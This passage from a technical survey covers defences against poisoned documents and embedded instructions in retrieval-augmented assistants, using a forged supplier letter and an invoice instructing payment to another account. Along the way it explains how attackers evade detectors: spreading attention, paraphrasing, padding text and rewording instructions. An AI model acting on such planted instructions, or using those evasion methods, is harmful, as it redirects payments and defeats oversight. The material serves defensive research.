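Ren and colleagues found a more useful signal in how the model spreads its attention over the retrieved documents. For a document *D_k* with *L_k* tokens, they add up the attention weights α_t,j from every generated token *t* to every token *j* in the document, and divide by the document's length:

Attn(D_k) = (1/L_k) Σ_t Σ_j α_t,j.

Dividing each document's score by the total for all documents gives a set of shares *w_k* that add up to 1. The document-attention entropy is then

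H_doc = −Σ w_k ln w_k.

It is highest when every document has the same share and falls as one document takes over. Suppose the context contains the forged letter and four old Northgate invoices. With equal shares of 0.2, the entropy is ln 5 = 1.61 nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. If the letter's share is 0.8 and each invoice's is 0.05, then

H_doc = −(0.8 ln 0.8 + 4 × 0.05 ln 0.05) = 0.18 + 0.60 = 0.78 nats.

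Attention had clearly lower entropy in poisoned contexts than in clean ones, and the planted documents received the extra attention. Ren and colleagues call this attention collapse. Their detector, D-SCAN, is a linear classifier, which compares a weighted sum of measurements with a threshold. The measurements include the entropy and variance of attention across documents and across tokens. They also include each document's share of the attention, so D-SCAN can indicate which document received the most.

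### How well D-SCAN separates clean from poisoned

The researchers tested D-SCAN on three benchmarks, with one clean and one poisoned version of every question. They report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned case gets a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Suppose three poisoned cases score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three clean ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The poisoned case scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89. But catching all three poisoned cases requires a threshold of 0.4 or lower, which also flags at least one of the three clean cases. The AUC measures how well the scores rank the cases, so a developer still has to check how many false alarms a particular threshold produces.

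Ren and colleagues compared D-SCAN with three other detectors. ReDeep and HaloScope detect hallucinations, while RevPRAG (Tan, Luan and colleagues, 2024) uses the model's activations to recognise poisoned answers. Ren and colleagues also asked several language models directly whether the context was poisoned, and Qwen2.5-7B did best.

| Detector | AUC on 2Wiki | AUC on HotpotQA | AUC on MuSiQue |
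|---|---|---|---|
| D-SCAN, ten answers per question | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| D-SCAN, one answer per question | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| ReDeep | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| RevPRAG | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| HaloScope | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, asked directly | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.85 |

The row for one answer per question matters most for a live system, because generating ten answers takes about ten times as much computation. With one answer, D-SCAN's lead over Qwen is only one to three points. On F1, a score that combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, Qwen does better on all three benchmarks (0.85, 0.76 and 0.83, against 0.80, 0.74 and 0.80). Qwen also needs no access to the answering model's internals. Its result may not carry over to other models, since two larger Qwen models did worse and Llama-3.1-8B scored barely above chance.

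D-SCAN also flagged poisoned contexts when the model did not give the attacker's answer, although it was more accurate when the attack succeeded. Such an alarm could alert the company to a forged letter before it causes a bad payment.

Ren and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that attention across documents is the dominant signal. On 2Wiki, removing the document measurements lowered the AUC from 0.93 to 0.81, while removing the token measurements lowered it to 0.86. On HotpotQA, the token measurements mattered more, since the AUC fell to 0.75 without them and to 0.80 without the document measurements. On MuSiQue, removing either set lowered the AUC by about the same amount. The entropy of the attention shares across five documents is easy to explain, but it accounts for only some of D-SCAN's accuracy.

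### Two very different scores for one detector

RevPRAG did much better in its developers' own tests. Tan and colleagues record the activations at the last token of the input, from every layer, before the model writes anything. They train a neural network to place the activations from correct answers close together and those from poisoned answers far from them. They then give each new case the label of its nearest neighbour in a reference set of labelled examples, 100 by default. Across five language models and three datasets, RevPRAG caught 97% to 99.9% of poisoned answers and wrongly flagged 0.1% to 7% of correct ones. It still caught at least 97% when only one of the five retrieved passages was planted.

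These figures are hard to reconcile with an AUC of 0.71 to 0.75. One likely reason is that Tan and colleagues used only contexts in which the attack had succeeded or the model had answered correctly, which leaves out the unclear cases in between. Ren and colleagues included failed attacks as well. The two teams also used different language models and mostly different questions, and Ren and colleagues had an interest in their own detector performing better. The lower figures are probably the safer guide, because nobody removes the unclear cases from a real mailbox beforehand.

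### Removing the passage with the most attention

*Through the Stealth Lens* (Choudhary, Palumbo and colleagues, 2025), a separate and earlier study, found the same concentration of attention and used it to filter the context. Its Attention-Variance Filter calculates each passage's percentage of the total attention, then the variance of those percentages. If the variance exceeds a threshold, the filter removes the passage with the largest share and computes the variance again. It stops when the variance is low enough or when it has removed as many passages as the developer allows.

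Choudhary and colleagues set the filter's threshold at 26.2, one standard deviation above the average score for clean contexts. With ten passages, the filter would act if one passage had roughly a quarter of the attention and the other nine shared the rest equally. If clean scores followed a bell curve, about one clean context in six would lose a passage. The researchers accept this because losing one legitimate passage out of ten rarely changes the answer.

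The tests placed one planted passage among ten. The poisoned version of a context had higher variance than the clean version in 78% of cases on average, whereas guessing which version was poisoned would be right 50% of the time. The 78% figure covers only successful attacks.

The filter can also protect a model whose internals the developer cannot read. For GPT-4o, the researchers ran the same documents through the open model Mistral-7B and used Mistral's attention to decide what to remove. On questions about recent news, the attack success rate fell from 33.4% to 5.2% for embedded instructions and from 26.6% to 10.6% for false facts. Accuracy without an attack also fell, from 69.8% to 61.6%. The filter worked somewhat better against embedded instructions, like the one in Document B's invoice, than against false facts. D-SCAN's published tests used only false facts.

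Choudhary and colleagues then tried to defeat their own filter by optimising the planted passage to produce the wrong answer while keeping attention evenly spread. The attack succeeded on up to 35% of questions, in tests of 20 questions per dataset. It took up to 10,000 seconds (almost three hours) of computing per question and required full access to the model and to the other passages in the context. An £18,400 payment could justify three hours of computing for a criminal, but obtaining the company's model and the exact documents it retrieves would be much harder.

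### One decisive document may be genuine

Unlike the Wikipedia passages in D-SCAN's tests, the planted passages were false, and an attacker's method had shaped them to push the model towards one answer. Ordinary retrieved passages are often less direct. The study would be more convincing with a third condition, in which two true passages state the correct answer as directly as the planted ones stated theirs. If attention collapsed there too, the detector would be responding to directness rather than to poisoning.

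This matters for payments because one document often settles the question. The model has to copy the amount of the September invoice from the invoice itself. A genuine letter about a new bank account would probably draw as much attention as a forged one. D-SCAN may add to the problem because it divides attention by length. If a 60-token notice and a 600-token contract receive the same total attention, the notice scores ten times as high.

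Choudhary and colleagues explicitly assume that at least two legitimate passages support the right answer. If only one does, the model may give it so much attention that their filter removes it. For a request to pay the September invoice, the filter could remove the invoice itself.

The nearest thing to the missing test comes from a different detector, TRACE, described in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026). TRACE looks for influential words that recur across the retrieved documents. It measures a word's influence with gradients, which show how strongly a tiny change to the word's internal representation would affect the probability of the phrase "Yes, the answer is:". In its balanced setting, TRACE keeps phrases that are influential in at least four of five documents. It then repeats the measurement with each of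 those phrases as the target and raises an alarm if the same influential words appear in at least three documents.

With this setting, TRACE caught 88% of poisoned contexts and wrongly flagged 13% of clean ones. The researchers then assembled 17 clean contexts in which at least three passages directly supported the correct answer. The false-positive rate rose to 39%, and in about four-fifths of those false alarms the word TRACE singled out was the correct answer. Seventeen contexts are too few for a precise rate, but an increase is what one would expect from a detector that responds to agreement. Chen and colleagues say that TRACE cannot tell an honest consensus from a malicious one.

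TRACE and the attention detectors also miss different kinds of attack. A single forged letter would probably escape TRACE, because the account number ending in 9082 would appear in only one document. Several copies of the letter would be harder for an attention detector to catch, because the attention would be spread across them. In the earlier example, one letter with 80% of the attention gave an entropy of 0.78 nats. If two forged letters split that 80% evenly and three invoices share the rest, the entropy rises to 1.27. If all five documents are copies of the letter, each can have an equal share, which gives an entropy of 1.61, the same as for an evenly read clean context. Choudhary and colleagues limit their claims to attacks in which planted passages are a minority, and the original PoisonedRAG experiments did not meet that condition.

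All of these studies either used roughly equal numbers of clean and poisoned contexts or reported results for the two separately. In a mailbox where forgeries are rare, a much larger share of alarms would be false.

### Planted text that looks normal

Some detectors examine only the wording of each passage before the model uses it. A traditional measure is perplexity, computed from the probabilities that a language model gives to the *T* tokens of a text:

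perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σ ln P(y_t | y_<t)).

Perplexity is low for predictable text and high for garbled text, so it can expose attacks that add strings of odd characters to a passage. It fails against text written by a language model, which, as Munir and colleagues note, is often more fluent than genuine web pages. A filter that removes the least fluent documents from a supplier mailbox might keep the forged letter and discard a hurried but genuine email from Northgate.

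This is an example of a mismatch Xu and colleagues found, where defences assume planted text looks abnormal even though it can be fluent. They also found that few researchers test their defences against attackers who know how those defences work.

FilterRAG, the proposal of Edemacu and colleagues, shows what such an assumption looks like in practice. A small language model first answers the question from one passage alone. The filter then finds the words in the passage that are close in meaning to words in the question or in that answer, and computes

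Freq-Density = total occurrences of those words / number of different words in the passage.

The filter removes passages that score above a threshold, on the assumption that attackers pack their text with words from the question and the answer they want. It needs no access to the main model's internals. But if a forged letter has 60 different words and the matching words occur 24 times, its score is 24/60, or 0.40, and adding 60 new, unrelated words would halve it. The padding might also push the letter down the search results, so the attacker would have to balance a lower score against a lower search ranking. A short, genuine letter about a bank change would score as high as the forged one.

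Munir and colleagues measured how easily an attacker can get around a filter of this type. One part of their system discards passages whose opening words closely repeat the question. When the attacker paraphrased the question, this part caught almost nothing, and the passages ranked nearly as high in retrieval as before. The attack succeeded in 32% of cases on Natural Questions. This fell to 15% when a language model checked each passage against its own knowledge, but the check added 16 to 19 seconds per query. It also keeps any passage the model cannot judge, which would include most letters about a supplier's bank account.

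Xu and colleagues recommend that defences rely less on odd wording and more on where a document came from, how it affects many different queries, and how much it changes the answer. Attention-based detectors partly capture the last of these, since they respond to a document's apparent influence rather than its style. However, attention only roughly approximates influence, and Choudhary and colleagues do not claim that it measures causation. The leave-one-out test measures influence more directly and needs no access to the model's internals.

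## Language models used as safety filters

A safety filter is a language model that classifies inputs or outputs as safe or unsafe. It needs only the text of a query or an answer, so a company that rents its main language model can use one even though it usually cannot read that model's attention.

### From a policy to a label

The filter's prompt contains a written policy, the text to judge and a required format for the reply. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) includes a complete example. The example lists 16 categories of unsafe content, including malware, privacy violations, fraud and misinformation. It then presents the conversation, and the model must assess only its last message. The first line of the reply must be "safe" or "unsafe". If it is "unsafe", a second line must name the categories.

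An input filter receives only the user's query. An output filter receives both the query and the answer, because whether an answer is safe can depend on the question. For example, "about twenty tablets" could be harmless in reply to a question about a monthly prescription but dangerous in reply to one about an overdose. When the clerk asks for a summary of Northgate's September invoice, the output filter receives the request and the summary, and should return "safe".

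Meta trained its Llama Guard models specifically as safety filters, but a general-purpose model can do the same job with the same prompt. Some filters offer more than two labels. Qwen3Guard, from the Qwen team, has a middle label, "controversial", which developers can treat as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode).

### How well filters recognise harmful content

*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 systems from 17 developers, none of which employs the researchers. The best systems detected 93% to 96% of harmful content across 11 categories, with few false alarms. Specialised filters did as well as general models such as GPT-5.4 and typically ran about five times faster.

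These results cover only clear cases, since the researchers left out borderline requests. Scores are lower on other benchmarks. *RealGuard* (2026) combines five sets of model answers and reports that Llama Guard 4 caught only 53% of the harmful ones. The filter's F1 score was 64%, compared with 81% for the largest Qwen3Guard model in strict mode. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) reports average scores across six benchmarks: 84% for Qwen3Guard, 81% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard and 80% for Nvidia's Nemotron-3.5-Safety. Both papers introduce competing filters, so small differences between these scores mean little.

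### Detectors of embedded instructions

A second kind of filter looks for text that tries to direct the model, whether or not the text itself is harmful. Developers usually run it on each retrieved document or tool output (the data an external function returns) before the main model reads it. Two findings support keeping this job separate from content filtering. In *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) found that single filters for many kinds of threat suffer from interference, because each kind needs a different boundary between safe and unsafe. When Waibl and colleagues scored planted instructions separately, two dedicated detectors outperformed the general models.

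Detectors differ in how they work and in what they do with a flagged document. Prompt Guard 2, a small classifier from Meta, gives each text a safety score. *RAISED* (2026) describes a set-up that replaces any tool output scoring below 0.5 with a short notice in the context. PromptArmor, as *MetaPI* (2026) describes it, has a language model quote the planted instruction and then deletes only the quoted words. If both methods caught Document B, the Prompt Guard 2 set-up would remove the whole invoice, including the amount, while PromptArmor would leave everything but the instruction for the assistant to use. DataSentinel gives a model the document and a question whose answer is already known. If the model gives a different answer, an instruction in the document has probably interfered.

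The most informative comparison is *Passing the Test You Trained On*, in which Liu (2026) tested 15 detectors on the outputs of an agent's tools. Two of the benchmarks simulate such agents. AgentDojo covers office work, banking and travel, and τ-bench covers customer service for a shop and an airline. Liu replayed the correct tool calls for each task without running a language model, which produced outputs known to be harmless. Liu then planted instructions in the underlying data and replayed the calls. A third benchmark, BIPIA, contains emails, tables and code with planted instructions.

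The table's three detection columns show the share of planted instructions caught when the detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless texts. The last column shows the share of harmless AgentDojo tasks in which the detector, at its default threshold, would flag at least one tool output.

| Detector | Caught on AgentDojo | Caught on τ-bench | Caught on BIPIA | Harmless tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
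| Horizon-Labs | 82% | 100% | 38% | 0% |
| Wolf Defender | 74% | 91% | 4% | 3% |
| Prismor | 72% | 15% | 4% | 18% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 69% | 58% | 10% | 2% |
| Sheltron | 20% | 95% | 57% | 29% |
| PIGuard | 2% | 53% | 95% | 60% |

A company choosing a detector by BIPIA scores would pick PIGuard, which misses nearly every AgentDojo attack at this false-positive rate. At its default threshold, PIGuard catches more attacks but flags 29.5% of harmless tool outputs, including a message confirming a password change. An AgentDojo task has three or four outputs on average, so flagging this many is enough to block most tasks.

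The training data explains much of this pattern. PIGuard's training data included 1,116 full BIPIA inputs. It also included 53 of the 62 attack instructions that Liu later planted in τ-bench, but only as short prompts. PIGuard caught 52% of the tool outputs containing one of those 53 attacks and 56% of those containing one of the other nine, so having seen the wording before did not help. Horizon-Labs led on both agent benchmarks, although Liu found no overlap between them and its training data. Its developers had trained it on other instructions planted in documents and tool outputs. A detector for the payment assistant therefore needs testing on real invoices and supplier letters, in the format the retriever delivers.

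False alarms can also do more harm than the attacks they prevent. *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (2026) tested one small classifier with several agents. For an agent built on gpt-oss-120b, the classifier cut the attack success rate from 26% to 4%, but it also cut the share of ordinary tasks completed with no attack present from 62% to 39%. With Qwen3-32B, that share fell from 84% to 37%. Liu's results suggest that choosing a better detector can avoid most of that loss. But his attacks were fixed texts from public benchmarks, and he expects attackers who adapt to a particular detector to succeed more often.

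### Whether to show the filter the documents

An instruction detector needs the retrieved documents as input because they contain the instructions it is meant to detect. Developers can choose whether to give a content filter those documents too. If the filter receives only the clerk's request and the assistant's answer, it cannot determine whether the account number came from a signed contract or from a letter that arrived yesterday.

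*When Context Flips, Safety Breaks* (Choi and Kwon, 2026) tests safety checks on 24 scenarios in which new information makes a normally acceptable choice harmful. In one, the harmful choice releases an unauthorised payout of $2.4 million. Three checks that were given only the proposed action, including Llama Guard 4, caught none of the harmful choices. A language-model judge that was also given the current state of the system caught all 24 and allowed all 24 correct alternatives.

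Choi and Kwon call the judge's result an upper bound, because the judge had the same information as the agent and that information was true. Retrieved documents may be false. If the judge's only information about Northgate's bank came from Document A, it would probably approve the payment to the criminal.

The documents can also affect a filter's verdict when they are irrelevant to whether the text is harmful, an effect that She et al. measured.

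### How harmless passages change the verdict

The researchers tested five filters: Llama Guard 2, 3 and 4, and the general-purpose models gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B. They collected 6,795 harmful queries from seven benchmarks and retrieved five Wikipedia passages for each. Each input filter then labelled every query twice, once alone and once with the passages.

Eight language models answered the combined queries, producing 54,179 answers to test the output filters. Each filter labeled every answer twice, once with the plain query and once with the query and its passages. Because the answer stayed the same, any change in the label came from the passages shown to the filter.

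A flip is a case in which the two labels differ, and

flip rate = number of flips / number of cases.

A developer can compute the flip rate on live traffic because it does not require knowing the correct label. But it measures only consistency, so a filter that called everything safe would have a flip rate of zero. She and colleagues therefore also count negative flips, in which the filter's label was right without the passages and wrong with them.

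Adding the passages flipped the filters' input labels in 10.9% of cases on average, ranging from 3% to 24% across the five filters. On average, 72% of the flips were negative (from correct to incorrect), and the share of harmful queries that the filters missed rose by 7.3 percentage points. Llama Guard 4 did worst, with 24% of its labels flipping and about 90% of those flips negative. Out of 100 harmful queries, it would miss about 22 that it had flagged correctly without the passages, and would catch only about two that it had missed.

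Output labels flipped in 8.4% of cases on average, ranging from 5% to 15%. The answers had no correct labels, so the researchers judged 150 of the flips by hand, 30 for each filter, and found that 64% were negative. The share ranged from 33% for Llama Guard 3 to 80% for Llama Guard 4, although 30 flips per filter give only a rough estimate. A negative flip can be a missed harm or a false alarm. When the researchers added 50 flips on answers to harmless queries, 46.5% of the combined 200 flips were from safe to unsafe.

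A model may be stable as an input filter but unstable as an output filter, or the reverse. gpt-oss-20B was the second most stable of the five as an input filter but the least stable as an output filter. Llama Guard 4 was the least stable Llama Guard model on inputs but the most stable on outputs.

### What causes the flips

One passage was enough to cause most of the flips. As an output filter, gpt-oss-20B flipped in 12.4% of cases with one passage and 15.5% with eight. The other output filters' flip rates rose by no more than 1.5 points. For some filters, though, more passages made the flips on inputs more harmful. The share of Llama Guard 4's input flips that were negative rose from 55% with one passage to 95% with ten.

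Replacing the retrieved passages with random ones lowered the flip rate of four of the five output filters by 1.4 to 2.6 points. This suggests that text on the same subject is somewhat more distracting than random text, which still caused many flips. Using a different retriever also lowered most of the rates but did not eliminate the flips.

The researchers then repeated the input test with 1,569 harmless queries that filters often block by mistake. Labels flipped in about 14% of cases, but only a third of these flips were from "safe" to "unsafe", so the filters made fewer false alarms. Encyclopedia text seems to push input filters towards "safe", which makes them more accurate on harmless queries but less accurate on harmful ones. The researchers suggest that filters may associate informative prose with safety, or may default to "safe" when a longer context makes them uncertain, but they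 did not test either explanation.

Two simple remedies helped little. More reasoning effort lowered gpt-oss-120B's flip rate by about 0.5 points on inputs and 1.5 on outputs. The smaller gpt-oss-20B often reached its token limit while reasoning and gave no verdict in about 20% of cases. The second remedy was a rewritten prompt that told the filters to ignore any retrieved passages. With it, all five output filters and three of the five input filters flipped less often, but the negative share rose for four of the input filters.

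All these passages were ordinary Wikipedia text, so the study shows that filters are unstable even without an attacker. It does not measure how often someone could obtain a "safe" label on purpose. An attacker who chooses a document's wording could presumably obtain that label more often than random Wikipedia text does, but that needs a separate test.

She et al. also assume that harmless documents should never change the label. This is reasonable for a question about making a weapon, which is dangerous whatever Wikipedia article comes with it. It is less reasonable for a payment, because whether a payment is acceptable depends on the contract, the invoice and the approved account. A developer can leave retrieved passages out of a general harm filter with little loss, but a check on whether a payment is justified needs some evidence about the supplier.

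### Newer filters and longer texts

The closest test of newer filters is *LongGuard*, in which Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) surrounded short harmful and harmless texts with clean Wikipedia passages. They measured recall, the share of harmful texts that a filter flags, for 15 filters or filter settings. They did not report flip rates, and they put the added text around the material being judged rather than alongside the query.

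| Filter | Recall at 256 words | Recall at 1,024 words | Recall at 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 56% | 25% | 7% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, strict | 88% | 85% | 33% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20B | 84% | 82% | 69% |
| NemotronGuard V3 | 78% | 69% | 17% |

The middle column is closest to the test by She and colleagues, which used five passages of at least 1,000 characters each, or roughly 800 words in total. At that length, Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard lost only two or three points of recall, while Llama Guard 4 lost more than half its recall. Some newer filters therefore probably work better with a few passages, but their recall also falls in long contexts.

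Much of the decline comes from harmless text diluting the harmful text. Lengthening inputs with harmless text cut average recall from 76% to 25%, while lengthening them with copies of the harmful text cut it only from 85% to 68%. Chen, Wu and Hu therefore split long inputs into segments of 64 to 512 words, judged each segment alone, and flagged the whole input if any segment was unsafe. With the segment size adjusted to the input's length, this method raised the average F1 of six filters from 65% to 82%. Qwen3Guard gained only five points, and the method requires more computation because the filter runs once per segment.

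### Document A and Document B at the filter

Suppose the assistant has read Document A and answers that Northgate's new account ends in 9082. The policy that She et al. used has categories for fraud and misinformation, but nothing in the answer indicates either. To detect the error, the filter would need access to the real account number, which ends in 4417. Waibl et al. state that filters classify harmful intent and types of content and do not audit factual accuracy. A false account number belongs to no harm category, so even a filter that detected all harmful content would let this answer through.

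An instruction detector would also find little in Document A, because the letter contains no instruction to the assistant. The letter might ask the company to update its records, but so would a genuine letter about a new account. Xu and colleagues make the general point that detecting injected instructions does not by itself stop someone from planting false material in the collection.

The detector is more likely to catch the instruction in Document B, where the notes field tells the assistant to send money to another account. AgentDojo's attacks also ask for actions, and the best detector caught 82% of them with few false alarms. The check has to run on the invoice itself, including the notes field, because the only trace of the instruction in the proposed payment is an account number. A harm filter would classify that payment as an ordinary transfer of £18,400.

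It is less clear whether showing the detector the clerk's request would help. Liu gave two general-purpose models the user's request and the tool output, and they caught 54% to 78% of the planted instructions on the two agent benchmarks, fewer than the best dedicated detectors. When he gave Sheltron the user's request, which its documentation does not provide for, it caught fewer AgentDojo attacks and raised more false alarms. *AlignSentinel* (2026), which separates instructions that fit the user's task from those that conflict with it, reports almost no errors in its own tests. Document B would be hard for that approach because the clerk does want to pay Northgate and the note appears to say where to send the money.

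The criminal could also remove the instruction from B and write "Remit to account 9082" in the notes field, as a genuine supplier might. The assistant might use that number less often, since the invoice may show the real account elsewhere, but the detector would have almost nothing to recognise.

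## Watching outputs over time and tracing bad documents

If a criminal deletes the embedded instruction from Document B and leaves only "Remit to account 9082", an instruction detector has almost nothing to detect. But a planted document often affects more than one answer, so a company that records what its assistant read, wrote and did can look for effects that appear only across many answers, then search for the document that caused them.

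### Patterns that no single answer shows

Xu and colleagues' survey distinguishes attacks on questions the attacker knows in advance, such as PoisonedRAG, from attacks that aim for an overall effect across questions the attacker cannot predict. Of the 64 attack papers in the survey, 31 are of the second kind, but only 2 of the 56 defence papers deal with such effects, and both mainly protect private data. Six of the 31 attacks try to extract such data. The other 25 mostly steer or block answers, and the survey lists no defence built for that problem. The survey covers papers up to April 2026 and a language model did much of the screening, so these counts show only a rough pattern.

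One such effect is a shift in stance. Suppose buyers often ask the assistant whether a supplier is reliable, and a competitor of Northgate plants several letters complaining of late deliveries. Each critical answer has a source and would pass a grounding check. The problem becomes visible when someone counts the answers and finds that 40% of those about Northgate were critical this month, up from 10% last month. Topic-FlipRAG, one of the attacks in the survey, changes the stance of answers on a topic without the attacker needing to know the exact questions.

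Other attacks make the system refuse to answer. A single refusal is normal and may even receive a high grounding score, but a rise in refusals from 2% to 8% of questions about one supplier needs an explanation.

A third pattern is one document contributing to many unrelated answers. The AGGD attack searches for a passage that the retriever will return for many different future questions. The log would show the same passage in the context for questions about invoices, holidays and printer repairs. A genuine staff handbook is also retrieved for many questions, so a new document that starts appearing in answers to many different questions within days is more suspicious than an old one with a high total number of retrievals.

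The last pattern is an unusual run of calls to one function. Suppose an average of one supplier a week changes its bank account, and the changes are independent. Six or more changes would then happen by chance in only about 0.06% of weeks, so such a run is suspicious even if each letter looks genuine.

### What to record

Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* summarises 2026 guidance by security specialists from AWS and the SANS Institute. The specialists advise companies to send every prompt, tool call and response to storage that nobody can alter, so that investigators can reconstruct how an agent reached a decision.

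For a RAG system, the log also needs the identifier and version of every passage in the context. Without them, an investigator who hears in November about a bad payment from September cannot tell what the model read, because the collection changes daily. The log should also include the model version, the supplier concerned, and the arguments of each function call. It will contain bank details and private messages, so the company has to restrict access to it.

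Some counts need a label for each answer, such as "refusal" or "critical of the supplier", which a small classifier can assign. The software can also track embedding drift by averaging the embeddings of a week's answers on one topic and measuring how far that average has moved from its usual position. *Recent advances in defending the privacy attacks of large language models* (Aroua, Kammoun and colleagues, 2026) lists drift detection among the safeguards against leaks of patient data. Drift detection works poorly for payments, because replacing 4417 with 9082 barely changes a sentence's embedding.

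### Building a baseline

A baseline records the normal level of each count and how much it usually varies. The SANS and AWS guidance advises companies to start with their highest-risk agents and collect at least 30 days of data before tuning any detection rules. Baselines for human users do not apply to agents. For example, an AI coding tool that runs many processes at once will be abnormal by the standards of a system designed to monitor people.

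Help Net Security points out that the highest-risk agents keep running while the baseline data comes in. The payment assistant would handle real money for a month without tuned alarms. If Document A is already in the mailbox on the first day, the baseline will also include payments to the account ending in 9082 as normal. The company can reduce this risk by comparing the first month's payments with its vendor master file before it accepts the data. Permission checks on the payment function can also protect the company during that month, since they do not need a baseline.

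Thirty days is a short period for accounting. It usually includes only one month-end, which isn't enough to measure how much month-ends differ, and it may not include the year-end.

AWS's *Agentic security*, a blog post about the same guidance, recommends "living baselines" that adapt as agents change. AWS sells such a monitoring service, but the advice is reasonable because new suppliers and new model versions change what is normal. However, a baseline based on recent data also adapts to an attacker who makes changes slowly. If the share of critical answers about Northgate rises by one percentage point a week, it climbs from 10% to 36% in half a year, but no week looks unusual next to the one before. Keeping a fixed reference period alongside the moving one would expose the rise.

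### Control limits and alarms

A control limit is the value at which a count becomes too unusual to put down to chance. If a share *p* of *n* daily questions normally ends in a refusal, a common upper limit for that share is

p + 3 × √(p(1 − p) / n).

Suppose employees ask 5,000 questions a day about timber suppliers and the assistant normally refuses 2% of them, or 100. The alarm threshold is about 2.6%, or 130 refusals. An attack that adds 40 refusals brings the total to 140 and triggers the alarm.

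The same attack would go unnoticed in the company-wide figures. With 100,000 answers a day, of which 2,000 are normally refusals, the limit is about 2,133, and the attack raises the total only to 2,040. Separate counts for each topic or supplier are more sensitive but produce more false alarms. Each count exceeds its limit by chance on about 0.13% of days, so 500 counts produce roughly two false alarms every three days.

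The formula also assumes that every question has the same independent chance of a refusal. But real refusals come in clusters, such as when a shared folder goes offline, so a developer should check the limit against the variation in the baseline and compare month-ends with other month-ends. A second rule, which flags eight days in a row above the average, can catch small but lasting shifts. If the count is equally likely to fall above or below its average each day, the probability of eight days in a row above it is only 0.4%.

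An alarm also needs a planned response. The SANS and AWS guidance recommends circuit breakers, which automatically suspend an agent as soon as it crosses a threshold. Containment then covers the agent's credentials and sessions, outgoing network traffic, tools, and data access all at once. An attacker could deliberately trigger the breaker to stop all payments. If the alarm concerns a single supplier, the company can limit that damage by suspending only payments to that supplier.

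### Test questions with known answers

A company can also ask its assistant questions whose answers the company already knows. Every night, software could ask the assistant which account Northgate uses for invoice payments and compare the reply with the vendor master file. If the reply changes from 4417 to 9082, the company learns about Document A before a clerk asks for a payment.

This test needs no baseline, so it works during the first 30 days. Because the right answer comes from a record outside the retrieved documents, the test also catches plain false facts, which grounding checks and safety filters usually miss. An alarm nearly always means something is wrong, though sometimes the problem is that the company's own record is outdated.

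The test has to use the live retriever and the current collection, or it will miss the planted document. The payment function must be disconnected so that the test cannot send money. The answer sheet has to stay out of the collection, or the assistant could read it. The questions should resemble those clerks ask, because small changes in wording can change which passages the retriever selects.

Asking several versions of each question makes a planted letter more likely to be detected. If the letter changes the answer 40% of the time and the attempts are independent, one question misses it 60% of the time, but all five miss it only about 8% of the time when five versions are asked. The attempts are rarely fully independent, so the real improvement will be smaller.

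The main limit of test questions is coverage. A company with 500 suppliers can test every account number each night, but it cannot write a question for every statement in its contracts. It should start with the facts that its critical functions depend on.

### Why most alarms can be false

Detectors that judge single answers, such as those based on confidence or attention, run into a problem of scale when they monitor everything. Suppose an assistant gives 100,000 answers a day, of which 10 are poisoned, and a detector catches 90% of the poisoned answers and wrongly flags 5% of the others. It raises 9 true alarms and about 5,000 false ones. The share of alarms that are true is

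9 / (9 + 5,000) ≈ 0.2%,

or about one in 557. If each alarm takes three minutes to review, a day's alarms take about 250 hours.

RevPRAG reports a range of false-positive rates that includes 5%. The table shows the effect of a lower rate and of monitoring only the critical function. It assumes that 2,000 of the daily answers propose payments, including 8 of the 10 poisoned answers.

| What the detector monitors | False-positive rate | True alarms a day | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are true |
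|---|---|---|---|---|
| All answers | 5% | 9 | 5,000 | 0.2% |
| All answers | 0.1% | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| Payments only | 5% | 7 | 100 | 7% |
| Payments only | 0.1% | 7 | 2 | 78% |

Monitoring only payments reduces false alarms about as much as making the detector fifty times more precise, and it is much easier to do, but it leaves two poisoned answers a day unmonitored. The table also assumes that the detector still catches 90% of poisoned answers at the lower false-positive rate. In practice, a detector with a stricter threshold usually misses more of them.

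Another way to use the stream is to group alarms by document. Suppose the forged letter was in the context for all nine of the true alarms and for only one other answer. At a false-positive rate of 5%, a harmless document used in ten answers a day would produce an alarm about once every two days, so nine alarms would stand out. But false alarms can also cluster on a harmless document. A detector that reacts to a genuine letter announcing a new bank account may do so every time that letter is in the context.

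### From a wrong answer to a document

Once the company knows that an answer was wrong, it has to find the cause. Xu and colleagues found only four defences that work mainly on the document collection. Two record where documents come from, and the other two trace wrong answers back to the documents that caused them.

The first tracing system is RAGForensics, which Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, describe as a loop:

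1. Take a question and the wrong answer that a user reported.
2. Retrieve the *K* most relevant passages from the collection.
3. Show a language model the question, the wrong answer and one passage at a time. Ask whether the passage tries to induce that answer, whether or not the answer is correct. The model gives a short explanation and then a yes or no.
4. Set aside every passage labelled "yes" and retrieve *K* passages again from the rest.
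5. Stop when *K* different passages have received a "no".

Suppose *K* is five, the question is which account Northgate uses, and the wrong answer is 9082. The first search returns the forged letter, two forwarded copies and two old invoices. The model outputs "yes" for the letter and its copies and "no" for the invoices. The next search excludes the three letters and brings up passages that had ranked lower, perhaps including a fourth copy. The loop continues until the list contains five harmless passages, so it can find planted text that was not in the context when the assistant gave the wrong answer.

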